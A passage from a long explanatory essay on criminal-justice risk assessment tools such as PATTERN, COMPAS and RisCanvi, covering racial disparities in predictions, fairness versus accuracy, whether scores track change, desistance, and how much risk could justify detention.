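At every risk level, Black and Hispanic men reoffended less often than white men, the reverse of what ProPublica found for Black defendants in Broward County. The National Institute of Justice also found that, among men with identical scores, Black men were on average 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men, Hispanic men 4.3 points and Asian men 9.3 points. PATTERN therefore overpredicts these groups' risk relative to white men. The gaps are similar for women, at 7.9 points for Black women, 4.4 for Hispanic women and 9.9 for Asian women, although the last figure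 is based on only 96 people and could be due to chance. For Black men and women, the gap has grown since the previous year's releases.

The false positive rate for Black men is 2.14 times the rate for white men. The formula breaks that ratio into three factors, which multiply together: 1.32 for the higher base rate among Black men, 1.23 because PATTERN flags a larger share of the Black men who do reoffend, and 1.32 because its warnings about Black men are less often right. Different base rates would have produced some gap in any case, and one might expect a single cut point to catch more reoffenders in a group with higher scores. But base rates cannot explain the third factor, because a higher base rate should, other things equal, make warnings more reliable.

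The scores underestimate risk for Native American men, who were 12.5 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white men with the same score. Native American men rated low risk reoffended about as often as Black men rated medium risk (56% and 55%). If both groups had low scores for violent reoffending, only the Native American men would qualify for the five extra days of credit that lower-risk people can earn for every 30 days of programmes.

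The direction changes again on the violent scale, where Black men were 4.9 points more likely to have an arrest for violence than white men with the same score. Lowering all scores for Black men would therefore improve the general scale but make the violent one worse.

The National Institute of Justice has replied to criticism partly by pointing out that no tool can satisfy every definition of fairness. This is true but does not answer the complaint about overprediction, because it is mathematically possible for a score to mean the same thing in every group. The institute seems to accept this, since it calls the disparity its "leading concern" about PATTERN. Its better replies explain why the disparity is hard to fix. Arrest records may be biased, so a measure based on reconviction might shrink the gap, but nobody knows yet. A correction also has to work for five groups at once, while most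 research covers two.

The attorney general's new 2022 cutoffs do not solve the problem either, because a single cutoff cannot make a score of 36 mean the same thing for everyone.

### How much does fairness cost?

Many researchers argue that making a tool treat groups more equally makes it less accurate, and that the lower accuracy leads to more crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, dispute the second claim.

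They trained a model on the COMPAS data and then adjusted it until it rated Black people and everyone else low risk at almost the same rate. Measured against rearrest, accuracy fell by 31% for Black people, which seems like a large loss, and by 5% for others. The adjusted model wrongly rated 2 Black people high risk, down from 63, but wrongly rated 250 low risk, up from 107. (The article calls the mistaken high-risk ratings false negatives at this point, though elsewhere it uses the term in the usual way.)

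Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that rearrest is the wrong measure of accuracy. In survey data they cite, Black people account for an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users in the United States but 29% of drug arrests. A model that stops predicting such arrests becomes less accurate by that measure without allowing more crime. They also estimate that a Black person's COMPAS score is 12% to 19% higher than that of an otherwise similar person, although this estimate depends on the records capturing every other relevant difference.

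The argument shows that the measured figure may be too high, but not by how much. Some of those 250 people presumably did commit new crimes, and without a record of actual offending nobody can say how many. The argument is also more convincing for drug possession, where police have a lot of discretion over whom to search, than for robbery, where a victim usually calls them.

Their other argument is easier to test. They draw on work by Emily Black and others, who argue that almost any prediction problem has many models that are about equally accurate. If so, an agency can often pick one that treats groups more equally and lose very little accuracy.

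### Seventy-eight scores for one prison system

Singh and Castillo tested that idea in a June 2026 study of RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, using 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. They first corrected their labelling algorithm until it reproduced the official labels for every release from 2010 to 2015.

Researchers tested the scores on 1,881 people released in 2019 and followed for five years, until 2024. The version of RisCanvi that prisons use missed 84% of those who reoffended. Its overall accuracy was 71.5%, about the same as predicting that nobody would reoffend, since 71% of the group did not.

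RisCanvi missed five reoffenders out of six, which may partly reflect where the cut point was set rather than the quality of the score. It wrongly flagged only 5% of the people who did not reoffend, and a lower cut point would have caught more reoffenders but produced more false alarms. The study does not report an AUC, which would help show whether the cut point or the score was responsible. Still, with so many reoffenders missed, officials have little reason to be reassured by a low rating.

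To build replacements, Singh and Castillo coded all 43 items so that a higher value always meant a worse answer, and allowed only whole-number weights of zero or more. Progress can then never raise a score. They say this ensures that progress lowers the score, which is slightly too strong, because progress on an item with a weight of zero leaves the score unchanged.

The researchers ran the search from ten starting points. Around each result, they looked for other scoring rules whose error was within one percentage point of that result's, and kept those with the smallest gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. This produced the 78 rules that all gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of the people. Two rules picked at random agreed about a given person 91% of the time, and they disagreed mostly about people whose scores were close to the cut point.

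Singh and Castillo propose using each person's lowest score, so that the tool predicts reoffending only if all 78 rules do. They base the idea on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused, and add that prisoners rarely have the information to contest a score themselves.

The table compares this lowest-risk rule with three alternatives on the 2019 releases. The single points score is the best rule from each search before any adjustment for group differences. CatBoost is a more complex machine-learning model that a 2024 audit recommended as a replacement for RisCanvi.

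| | Reoffenders missed | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | Accuracy | Largest gap in false positive rates between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as used | 84.3% | 5.2% | 71.5% | 7.5 points |
| CatBoost | 12.1% | 46.6% | 63.6% | 11.4 points |
| Single points score | 17.0% | 43.0% | 64.6% | 2.5 points |
| Lowest-risk rule | 31.1% | 27.8% | 71.2% | 0.5 points |

The last column supports the claim that models can be made fairer with little loss of accuracy. When both kinds of error count equally, the simple scores performed about as well as CatBoost, and they treated the groups more evenly. But as in the COMPAS dispute, equal error rates don't make warnings equally reliable for groups that reoffend at different rates. Across the decade, 50% of people under 30 reoffended, compared with 36% of older people. If those rates applied to the 2019 releases, then with equal error rates of this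 size, a warning would be right about 71% of the time for younger people and 58% of the time for older ones.

The lowest-risk rule is more accurate than a single score partly because most people do not reoffend, so predicting low risk is usually correct. Singh and Castillo also point to their training data, which included people released between 2015 and 2018 who had reoffended but nobody from those years who had not, because the five-year follow-up was incomplete. Models trained on such data may well produce scores that are too high, and taking the lowest of 78 scores would offset this. Raising the cut point of a single score might have a similar effect, but the study does not test this simpler remedy. It compares the rule with combining the models' predictions, choosing a model at random and taking the highest risk.

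Whether the lowest-risk rule misses more reoffenders or wrongly flags more people depends on what it is compared with. About 545 of the 1,881 people reoffended. The rule misses about 170 of them, compared with about 93 for the single points score and 66 for CatBoost. Compared with the points score, it misses about 77 more reoffenders but wrongly flags about 200 fewer people. Compared with the tool that Catalan prisons use today, it would catch about 290 more reoffenders but wrongly flag about 300 more people.

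## Can a score tell that a person has changed?

The First Step Act requires the Justice Department to test whether changes in a person's PATTERN score during custody predict that person's conduct after release. The degree to which they do is called *dynamic validity*. A tool can rank people well and still fail this test. If the points people lose in prison were unrelated to their later conduct, their first scores would predict reoffending at least as well as their last ones.

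PATTERN passes that basic check. For men released in fiscal 2019, the National Institute of Justice found that the first score on the general scale had an AUC of 0.739 and the last had an AUC of 0.775. The gain is small, about four more correctly ordered pairs in every 100, but there was some gain on all four scales.

The institute's consultants then looked at the 29,954 men and 4,139 women who had at least two assessments. Prison staff assess people when they arrive, after seven months, and then once a year, so the analysis leaves out anyone who left prison before a second assessment. The table shows how many men changed risk level between their first and last assessments, and how many in each group reoffended within three years.

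| Change in risk level | Share of men, general scale | Reoffended | Share of men, violent scale | Arrested for violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 30.5% | 35.5% | 25.8% | 10.4% |
| Same | 66.5% | 47.4% | 68.0% | 20.2% |
| Higher | 3.0% | 64.8% | 6.1% | 23.5% |

The order is the same for women. On their general scale, 22.7% of those who fell a level reoffended, compared with 29.1% of those who stayed at the same level and 55.9% of those who rose.

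On the general scale, ten times as many men's scores fell as rose, partly because the scoring rules make a fall more likely. A man who has just arrived has usually completed no courses and received no incident reports. From then on, he can lose up to 12 points for courses and gain up to 9 for incident reports, and getting older can only lower his score. The average man lost 7.5 points. A man's score can therefore be expected to fall during an uneventful sentence, and only a larger fall than expected sets him apart.

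### Comparing people who started with the same score

The gaps in the table are hard to interpret because the men started at different risk levels. A man who arrives at high risk cannot rise a level, so the group that stayed at the same level includes everyone who arrived at high risk and never came down. Some of the 12-point gap between that group and the men whose level fell may reflect how likely they were to reoffend when they arrived. Starting risk is a harder way to explain the result for men whose level rose, because none of them can have started at high risk, yet nearly two-thirds reoffended. However, there were only about 900 men in that group.

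The consultants handled this problem with a regression that holds the first score constant, which in effect compares people who arrived with the same score. On the men's general scale, each point added between the first and last assessments raised the odds of reoffending by 6%, and each point lost lowered them by about as much. Suppose two men arrive with the same score and the first loses 10 more points than the second. The second man's odds of reoffending are then 1.06¹⁰, or about 1.8, times as high as the first man's. If the second man's chance of reoffending is 50%, the first man's is about 36%.

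The regression also shows how much it helps to know a person's earlier score as well as the current one. Call the first score *F* and the last score *L*. The model is

log odds = a + b₁F + b₂(L − F),

which rearranges to

log odds = a + (b₁ − b₂)F + b₂L.

If b₁ and b₂ are equal, only the last score matters. They are nearly equal on the men's general scale, where each point on the first score raises the odds of reoffending by 5% and each one-point increase since then raises them by 6%. A man whose score has fallen to 30 is therefore about as likely to reoffend as a man who arrived with 30 and stayed there. An official who has the current score learns very little more from knowing that it used to be higher.

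A man's first score matters somewhat more for violence. On that scale, each point on the first score raises his odds of a violent arrest by 9%, and each point of increase since then raises them by only 7%. If two men have the same last score, the one who started 10 points higher has odds about 20% higher.

The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) also found that, among people released a year earlier, those who fell a risk level did best and those who rose did worst. The same two consultants, Ryan Labrecque and Rhys Hester, worked on both reviews. They also co-wrote a journal article on PATTERN's dynamic validity (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025), in *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment*). The finding would be more secure if a team with no role in the official reviews replicated it.

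### Birthdays and courses

The regression counts a point lost through ageing the same as a point lost by taking a course. Critics of PATTERN suspected that ageing produced most of the change in scores, so the consultants calculated its share. Men lost an average of 7.5 points on the general scale, of which 2.4 points (32%) came from moving into an older age band. Ageing produced 47% of the change on the men's violent scale, 17% on the women's general scale and 7% on the women's violent scale.

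These figures understate the effect of time because they cover only the age item. People also lose points as their fights and escape attempts become less recent.

A bigger difficulty is that the shares show where the lost points came from, but not which of them predict reoffending. Getting older lowers the risk of reoffending, so the age points could account for most of the prediction and the points for courses could add little, and the regression would look much the same. Entering the two kinds of points separately would test this, but the published model includes only the total. So there is good evidence that a falling PATTERN score predicts less reoffending, but much weaker evidence that the part of the fall a person has earned does so.

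Even if the earned points do predict, it would not follow that the courses changed anyone. People choose whether to sign up and whether to keep going, and those who do may have been less likely to reoffend anyway. The bureau itself does not class its adult continuing education courses as programmes that reduce reoffending. PATTERN takes points off for them all the same, because people who complete them reoffend less often. That is a perfectly good reason to include an item in a forecast, but it is no reason to think that sending more people on the course would prevent crime. (Nor does it help to build a score that progress can never raise, as in the Catalan study. That fixes the direction of the points, not the effect of the progress.)

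### Finishing a programme as a signal

An experiment in New York shows that what predicts reoffending can differ from what reduces it. The Center for Employment Opportunities gives people leaving prison a four-day class, then a temporary job with a coach, then help finding a permanent job. The people in the experiment averaged seven convictions and five years in prison. Evaluators compared a group offered the full programme with a randomly chosen control group that got only basic help. After three years, 43% of the programme group had a new conviction, compared with 49% of the control group. Once the temporary jobs ended, the two groups were equally likely to be working.

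The gap between people who finished the programme and people who did not was much wider. The criminologists Shawn Bushway and Robert Apel report in *A Signaling Perspective on Employment-Based Reentry* (Criminology & Public Policy, 2012) that 10% of those who finished were arrested, convicted or jailed in the first year, compared with 44% of those who did not.

An evaluator would normally reject a comparison between people who finish a programme and people who drop out, because the two groups differ in ways that nobody has measured. Bushway and Apel argue that an employer wants to know about those differences. They use the idea of a *signal* from labour economics. A university degree can show an employer that an applicant is able and persistent, even if it taught the applicant nothing useful, because it takes an able student less effort to get one. In the same way, finishing a demanding programme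 can show that someone has given up crime, even if the programme had no effect on them.

Completing a programme can signal that a person has stopped offending only if the programme is voluntary and is harder for people who are still offending. If everyone must complete it, or everyone who attends passes, completion can't distinguish the two groups. Bushway, who trained as an economist, describes in *The Economist in Criminology* how he came to see selection bias differently: "maybe it's the act of agents trying to identify themselves as desisters." He is now working with Janos Toevs, who built a prison programme around signalling while serving a sentence.

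The figures of 10% and 44% overstate the signal, however, because an arrest could itself keep someone from finishing. To count as having finished, a person had to work in all four quarters of the first year, and someone in jail can't go to work. A fairer comparison includes only people who stayed out of trouble that year. Among them, 42% of those who had finished worked for at least six quarters in a row over the following two years, compared with 17% of the others. Finishing was therefore a strong signal of later steady work, but this comparison is not direct evidence about crime.

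The evidence that such programmes cause people to stop offending is weaker still. A second experiment, covering four similar programmes, found that about 55% of people in both the programme and control groups were arrested, convicted or jailed within a year. *Job-Related Programs for People on Supervision*, a later review, concludes that the best research has not found consistent improvements in employment either. Bushway and Apel suspect that the modest drop in convictions in New York came from the coaching rather than the jobs.

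A signal may also reveal something that was already true, whereas a dynamic factor is supposed to pick up a change that takes place during the sentence. A man who decided on the night of his arrest to give up crime may need two years to complete enough courses to move from medium to low risk. His score falls during those two years even though he had already changed.

PATTERN's points don't follow the logic of signalling very closely. If finishing a program matters because it was hard, harder programs should count for more. But on the men's general scale, finishing residential drug treatment takes off 4 points, only one more than a single parenting course.

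### When release depends on the course

Nobody released in fiscal 2019 took a course to improve a PATTERN score, because staff were not yet using the tool. Prisoners could already earn some rewards for taking part in programmes, including up to a year off the sentence under federal law for some people who completed residential drug treatment. The rewards are now much larger. Eligible prisoners can earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of programmes, plus the extra five if they are in the lower-risk group and their risk has not risen over two assessments in a row.

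An example with invented numbers shows how such rewards could affect a score. Suppose half the people in a prison have given up crime. Without a reward, 80% of them finish a certain course, as do 30% of the others, so 80 of every 110 people who finish (73%) have given up crime. The prison then starts giving time off for finishing, and the completion rates rise to 95% and 85%. Now only 95 of every 180 people who finish (53%) have given up crime, barely more than in the prison as a whole. The likelihood ratio of a finished course has dropped from 2.7 to 1.1. A score that still subtracts the same number of points for the course will underestimate the risk of many people who took it.

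Economists would expect this kind of *strategic compliance*, meaning good conduct aimed at the reward. It need not involve deceit, and a man who joins a drug programme for the credits may still stop using drugs. How much it matters depends on why the course predicted good conduct in the first place. If the course changes people, attracting more of them is a gain, and they deserve the points. If it only revealed who had already changed, a large enough reward will also attract people who haven't, and taking the course will no longer distinguish the two groups. PATTERN's data can't show which explanation is right.

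Some items are harder to game than others. People cannot change when they turn 41, so the age points will keep their meaning. Staying out of fights for six years is hard to fake, though if the reward is large, some people who would fight again after release will manage it. Short courses are probably the easiest to game.

The review of fiscal 2020 releases could be the first to show such effects, but the National Institute of Justice warned that its results would be hard to interpret. The pandemic affected early release decisions, and both the pandemic and the unrest of summer 2020 may have changed how police made arrests.

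Comparing men who qualify for the extra credits with men who do not could help with this. Only 57% of the men released in 2019 had sentences that would qualify. The pandemic also affected men who do not qualify, but they had no credits to gain. If finished courses stop predicting good conduct among men who qualify but still predict it among men who do not, strategic compliance is the likely reason. The comparison would be imperfect, because men who do not qualify may lose interest in courses that cannot bring their release closer.

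### Years free of crime

The most direct evidence that a person has stopped offending is years in the community without another offence. *Desistance* is the process of stopping offending and not starting again. Researchers usually study it through the *hazard*, the chance that someone with no new arrest so far will be arrested in the next year.

The risk of another arrest falls a long way as a person goes longer without one. Blumstein and Nakamura (2009), in *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, used records of more than 88,000 people whose first adult arrest in New York State was in 1980. They asked how long a person had to go without another arrest before their risk was no higher than the average for New Yorkers of the same age. The table gives their answers in years.

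| First arrest | Aged 16 | Aged 18 | Aged 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 8.5 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| Burglary | 4.9 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Aggravated assault | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

The average New Yorker is a fairly easy standard, because the average includes people with recent arrests. When the two risks matched, the chance of an arrest in the next year was still about 10%. Blumstein and Nakamura also compared the same people with those who had never been arrested. The difference in risk became very small but had not closed after 20 years. An employer willing to accept an extra risk of five percentage points would have to wait 4.8 years after a property crime at 18, or 8 years after a violent one.

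The true waiting times are probably somewhat longer, since the New York records miss arrests in other states. The results also may not apply to prisoners, because the people studied had been arrested for the first time and few of them went to prison. Bushway and Apel cite later research on people with serious criminal records which found similarly steep declines, though perhaps not all the way to the level of people with no record. In a study of 962 people convicted of felonies in Essex County, New Jersey, in the 1970s, about 30% had no further arrest in more than 20 years. Of those who stayed crime-free for the first 10 years, only 3.3% had a new conviction in the next 10.

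The pattern also holds for sexual offences, where public fear of reoffending is probably greatest and restrictions can last for life. Hanson reports in *Release from the sex offender label* that, for most people with such a history, the risk declines to the point of desistance after 10 years. The risk reaches that point sooner for people who adjust well in the first few years after release.

*Resetting Recidivism Risk Prediction* (Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a background check should estimate a person's risk as of the day of the check, not the day of their last contact with the justice system. A 60% risk estimate may have been correct at release, but it is wrong for someone who has since spent six years free without an arrest.

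PATTERN's tests followed people for only three years after release. The Office of Justice Programs, which funds crime research for the Justice Department, advises that follow-ups shorter than nine or ten years may miss part of desistance, the process by which people stop committing crimes. The tests can show that people whose scores fell were less likely to be arrested soon after release, but not that they had stopped offending for good.

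### A clean record in prison

The hazard can fall over time even if nobody changes, so a falling hazard doesn't prove that people gradually change. Suppose a group contains some people who have already stopped offending and others who continue at a steady rate. As those who continue are arrested, the people with no new arrest are increasingly those who had stopped from the start, so the average risk among them falls.

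Kurlychek, Bushway and Brame (2017), in *Long-term crime desistance and recidivism patterns*, compared these explanations using 18 years of data on the Essex County felons. In the best-fitting model, the risk of reoffending reaches a turning point and then declines for a long time. But a simpler model with two groups fitted almost as well, and fitted better in the later years. Kurlychek and colleagues take this as a sign that the gradual decline comes from sorting rather than from individuals slowly becoming safer. They estimate that about 25% of the people convicted had stopped offending more or less at once.

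If sorting is most of the story, a clean record works like the result of a test, and its value depends on how hard the test is. The following illustration uses invented numbers. Half of a group has desisted and will never offend again. The other half offend at random times, at an average rate of 0.5 offences a year, and every offence comes to light. The chance that one of these active offenders stays clean for *t* years is e^(−0.5t), which is 22% for three years. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a person with three clean years has desisted is

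0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.22) = 82%.

Now suppose the three years pass in prison, where there are few houses to burgle and no cars to steal. If custody cuts the chance to offend by four-fifths, the active offenders' rate drops to 0.1 a year, and 74% of them will have a clean record after three years. The same calculation gives

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.74) = 57%.

Three clean years raised the estimate from 50% to 82% in one case and to 57% in the other, although the two records look identical.

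| Clean years | Chance of desistance, in the community | Chance of desistance, in prison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 52% |
| 3 | 82% | 57% |
| 5 | 92% | 62% |
| 10 | 99% | 73% |

Fifteen clean years in prison would provide as much evidence that a person has stopped offending as three clean years outside. If only a quarter of the group had stopped at the start, as in Essex County, three clean years would raise the chance that a person has stopped to 60% in the community and 31% in prison.

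The example overstates how much a clean record in the community shows, because many real crimes never lead to an arrest. If only half of the offences led to an arrest, three clean years outside would raise the chance from 50% to 68% instead of 82%. The example may also understate how much a clean record in prison shows. Custody removes nearly all the opportunities for burglary or drunk driving, but not for violence, and people are provoked to fight more in some prisons than in most neighbourhoods. If custody removed only a fifth of the opportunities, three clean years inside would raise the chance to 77%. A clean disciplinary record is therefore better evidence of change in a man who used to get into fights than in a man who used to steal cars. PATTERN's general scale gives both men the same number of points for it.

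A rule violation in prison can be more informative than a clean record. In the example, a single offence shows that a person has not stopped offending, whether it happens in prison or outside. Real incident reports are less conclusive because they include minor rule-breaking that would not be a crime outside, and staff may not record violations consistently.

The best evidence of change is therefore hardest to get for the people whose release is in question. Blumstein and Nakamura note that someone in custody is not at risk of a new arrest until release, so the years inside should not count as clean time in their figures. In 2022, according to the National Institute of Justice, outside experts and campaigners asked the Justice Department to consider adding more dynamic factors to PATTERN, along with a decay factor that would make old convictions count for less as time passed. By the same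 reasoning, the case for decay is strong for years spent at liberty but much weaker for years spent in custody, where age may have lowered the risk but a clean record is much easier to keep.

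## How low must the risk be before someone is freed?

Even if a score tracked every change in a person perfectly, a parole board would still have to decide whether a given risk, such as a 20% chance of a violent crime, is low enough. Better accuracy can't settle this, because the answer depends on how bad a crime is compared with a confinement. In the Catalan study, taking the lowest of 78 scores instead of a single score missed about 77 more reoffenders but wrongly flagged about 200 fewer people. That is an improvement only if missing a reoffender is less than about 2.6 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone.

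### The threshold rule

A simple rule makes that comparison explicit. Let *p* be the chance that a person commits a crime if released, *H* the harm of the crime, *D* the harm of detention and *e* the share of the risk that detention prevents. The expected harm of release is pH. The expected harm of detention is p(1 − e)H + D, because part of the risk remains and the detention does harm of its own. Detention therefore does less harm than release only if

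**p × e × H > D.**

Put another way, the risk *p* has to be higher than D/(eH).

The risk used to justify detention must cover the same period as the detention. Among men at high risk of violence in the 2019 federal data, 38.7% were arrested for violence within three years. Spread evenly, that is a little over 1% a month, which is the relevant figure when deciding whether to hold one of them for another month.

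The term *e* is easy to forget. A man in jail can't burgle houses, but his time there may make him more likely to offend afterwards. Suppose a month in jail removes a 2.5% risk of a crime that month and adds 1 percentage point to his risk later. The net reduction is 1.5 points, so *e* is 0.6. If jail adds 3 points, *e* is negative and detention fails the test however dangerous he is. (Imai and colleagues have a name, "backlash", for defendants who would be rearrested only if a judge imposed cash bail, and propose scores that compare outcomes under both decisions.)

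The size of this effect is uncertain. The law professor Slobogin (2021), in *Preventive Justice*, cites a research review that found weak, inconclusive evidence that prison increases reoffending. Nam-Sonenstein (2024), in *Research roundup*, argues that jail before trial increases crime and reduces court attendance from the first day, though he writes for the Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns against heavy use of jail.

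In *Dangerous Defendants*, Mayson (2018) took values for the other two terms from earlier research. She used $40,300 as the cost of detaining an average state felony defendant until trial and $119,812 as the cost of an aggravated assault. If detention prevents all of the risk, the threshold is 40,300/119,812, or 34%. Detaining ten people who each have a 10% risk would cost $403,000 and prevent one assault on average.

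The threshold depends heavily on the values used. The table keeps Mayson's figure for detention fixed and uses the highest and lowest estimates she reports for the cost of an assault.

| Harm of the assault (H) | Share of risk prevented (e) | Risk needed to detain |
|---|---|---|
| $161,126 | 1 | 25% |
| $119,812 | 1 | 34% |
| $119,812 | 0.6 | 56% |
| $15,019 | 1 | Over 100%, so never |

The estimated cost of detention is probably too low, and correcting it would raise every threshold. The estimate relies on a study that inferred the value of freedom from what defendants paid for bail, but poor defendants can't pay what their freedom is worth to them.

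Even the 25% threshold is higher than the risks that bail tools usually report. According to Mayson, people in the top bracket of the federal pretrial tool had a 10% chance of rearrest for any crime before trial. People whom Florida's tool rated high risk had a 16% chance within six months. Those whom the Public Safety Assessment flagged for violence had about a 9% chance of a violent rearrest within six months.

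### A day in jail or a burglary

Dollar values are also flawed because a rich person can pay more than a poor one to avoid the same harm. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson (2022) avoided using dollar values by asking people to compare jail with crime directly, imagining themselves as both the detainee and the victim.

Stevenson explained the design on UVA Law's podcast *Common Law* (S4 Ep 7). Respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being the victim of a crime. They then chose between, for example, a month in jail and a burglary. Anyone who preferred jail was then offered a longer term, such as a year. After a few rounds, respondents said how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the burglary. They did the same for robbery and serious assault. Stevenson and Mayson didn't ask about strangers because they expected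 people to assume that a stranger in jail had probably done something bad, and so to care less about his suffering.

| Crime | Equally bad time in jail (median answer) | Crimes a month's detention must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 1 day | 30 |
| Robbery | 3 days | 10 |
| Serious assault | 1 month | 1 |

The answers were similar across race, gender and social class. They also barely differed among people with experience of either harm, as Stevenson and Mayson report in The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*. Nearly a third of respondents said they or a loved one had been incarcerated.

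On these values, a 50% chance of a serious assault within two weeks would be just enough to justify two weeks in jail. No tool can find people that dangerous. In one study of COMPAS, even the highest-risk group had only a 2.5% chance of a violent rearrest within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one violent offence, so the harm of detention would be about 40 times the benefit, even if every offence were a serious assault. Arrests miss many crimes, but even if only a quarter of violent crimes led to an arrest, the harm would still be about ten times the benefit.

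The figures for burglary and robbery are less reliable than the one for assault. They assume that a month in jail is thirty times as bad as a day, when the first day or two may do much of the damage. Using medians is also questionable, since the total harm depends on the average, and a few victims may suffer far more than the typical one. A few detainees may too, so it's hard to say whether this makes the figures too high or too low.

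A more serious gap is that *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* leaves out murder, rape and domestic violence, reasonably noting that nearly everyone would accept a lifetime in jail to avoid being murdered. The omission matters because a very large *H* can justify detention at a very small *p*. If a murder is as bad as 40 years (480 months) in jail, a chance of about 0.2% that a defendant will commit one in the next month is enough to justify detaining him for that month. Most defendants presumably pose a far lower risk, but a man who has just threatened to kill his former partner may not, and a judge would learn this from the facts of his case rather than from his score.

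Bambauer and Roth (2021) independently developed the same method to study sentences after conviction. They asked how long people would be willing to spend in prison to avoid various crimes, and their results suggest that courts routinely impose sentences more than ten times that long. The two teams compare their work in Inquest's *Choosing Freedom* and note one clear difference. Bambauer and Roth found that women were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack rather than go to prison, while Stevenson and Mayson found no significant gender difference. Both teams accept that people may imagine jail or crime inaccurately, and that the method leaves out harm to families and neighbours.

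### Releasing people by the sum

American law already claims to weigh these harms before trial. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed detention when the government's interest in safety outweighs the defendant's interest in liberty. It did not say how much risk that takes, and Stevenson and Mayson know of no statute or court that has set a numerical probability over a defined period. (Louisiana's parole law does have a cut-off, but it is a risk level.)

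The best argument for cost-benefit release is that officials make the trade-off whether or not they state it. A judge who jails people with a 2.5% monthly risk of serious assault treats a defendant's suffering as if it mattered one-fortieth as much as a victim's. Stevenson and Mayson suspect that this kind of discounting helps explain why American jails hold almost 500,000 people awaiting trial. Officials who had to write down the calculation would also have to defend the discount, which is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence.

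The argument can extend to people serving sentences. *Abolition by Algorithm*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, proposes using machine learning to free as many prisoners as possible without increasing crime, and estimates that at least 40% could be freed this way. This standard is more cautious than the threshold rule, which would accept some extra crime for a large enough gain in liberty.

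The obvious objection is that the calculation ignores what a person has done. It could justify freeing a murderer after a week if he was unlikely to kill again, or holding a man who has never committed a crime. Much of a person's risk may also come from facts for which nobody deserves jail. Stevenson herself says in the podcast that you wouldn't necessarily want to incarcerate someone for being 19 and living in a poor neighbourhood.

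### Risk within the limits of desert

Slobogin wants risk to decide the date of release, but only within a range that the crime deserves. The legislature would set the ranges. He suggests 10 to 30 years for aggravated murder, 3 to 10 for armed robbery or rape, 1 to 5 for aggravated assault, 1 to 3 for burglary and up to a year for a typical small drug sale. Everyone would serve the minimum, although for less serious crimes this could often be community service or another penalty outside prison. After the minimum term, a parole board of experts would have to release the person unless a risk assessment tool showed a high risk of violent crime.

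Several further rules would limit detention after the minimum. The board would have to choose a community programme over prison if the programme could protect the public. The state would have to offer any available treatment that could shorten the person's time in prison. The board could send a released person back only if their risk category had changed, so a missed appointment would not be enough.

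The proposal relies on the idea that desert is too vague to fix an exact sentence. The legal scholar Norval Morris argued in the 1970s that it can only rule out punishments that are clearly too harsh or too lenient. Slobogin supports this with a survey he ran with Lauren Brinkley-Rubinstein. Even after they removed the most extreme answers, the sentences respondents chose ranged from nothing to four years for stealing a pie, and from one day to the death penalty for letting pit bulls escape and kill someone. If ten years and three years are both fair for an armed robbery, Slobogin argues, the state should start with three and justify any additional time by the need to prevent crime.

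The sentencing scholars Andrew von Hirsch and Andrew Ashworth object that people who commit equally serious crimes should get nearly equal punishments, with differences of perhaps 5% to 10%. Under Slobogin's ranges, one armed robber could serve three years and another ten for the same crime, partly because the second was younger. Slobogin replies that nobody can measure desert well enough to know that two robbers deserve the same punishment, and that people with equal risk would still get equal treatment.

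His reply shows that desert is imprecise, but it doesn't show that risk is a fair basis for choosing within the range desert allows. A board that relied on PATTERN's high rating for violence, which is wrong more often than right, would also keep many men in prison to prevent violence that wouldn't have happened. The ranges do limit how much longer they could be held, so a false alarm could keep a burglar in prison for two extra years, but not twenty.

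### The queue at the motor vehicle office

People awaiting trial have not been convicted, so there is no minimum time they deserve to serve. Mayson asks whether the state may detain them for posing a level of risk it would tolerate in anyone else.

Mayson imagines a state that runs a risk tool on everyone who visits its motor vehicle office. The tool uses criminal records to find visitors with at least a 16% chance of arrest in the next six months, and the state briefly jails them. Most people would find this outrageous. But a defendant with a 16% risk is no more dangerous than these visitors, and he is also presumed innocent. Mayson calls her conclusion the *parity principle*: the state may detain a defendant to prevent unrelated future crimes only if it could detain an equally dangerous person who faces no charge.

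A defendant differs from the visitors in some ways. He might flee or threaten a witness, but Mayson's principle does not cover those risks. The charge may also be evidence that he is dangerous, but if so, it should already have raised his estimated risk. He is also cheaper to detain because the police have already arrested him. Mayson puts the cost of arresting someone else at $900, which raises the threshold in her example from 33.6% to 34.4%, a difference too small for any tool to detect.

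The parity principle doesn't set a threshold by itself, and a state could satisfy it by detaining more free people instead of fewer defendants. Mayson accepts that detention for risk alone is sometimes right. American law already allows it in some forms, such as quarantine and the commitment of sex offenders after their sentences end. She suggests that nothing less than a substantial likelihood of serious violent crime within six months could justify it. The principle is most useful as a check on prejudice, because an official who wants to jail a defendant with a 16% risk has to explain why the same risk would be acceptable in a free person.

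### Holding nobody for a prediction

*Preventive Confinement* (Dershowitz, 1973) opens with a science-fiction "sanity meter" that stands in public places and rates each person's potential for dangerous conduct from zero to ten. Many early critics of preventive detention argued that no such meter could work, but a deeper objection would apply even if it worked well.

The philosopher Antony Duff holds that the state should leave responsible adults free to decide how to act, and may coerce them only once they begin to commit a crime. A man with a 50% chance of committing an assault next week can still choose not to. If the state locks him up now, it treats that choice as already made, and he can't prove it wrong. Detaining him differs from punishing him for an assault, because he could have avoided the punishment by not committing one. It also differs from quarantine, because an infected person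 can't choose not to be contagious.

In *Preventative Pretrial Detention and the Failure of Interest-Balancing Approaches to Due Process*, Alschuler (1986) would allow some detention before trial, but only with significant proof of past wrongdoing or of an inability to control one's behaviour. Without such proof, he argues, no government interest is important enough to justify detention.

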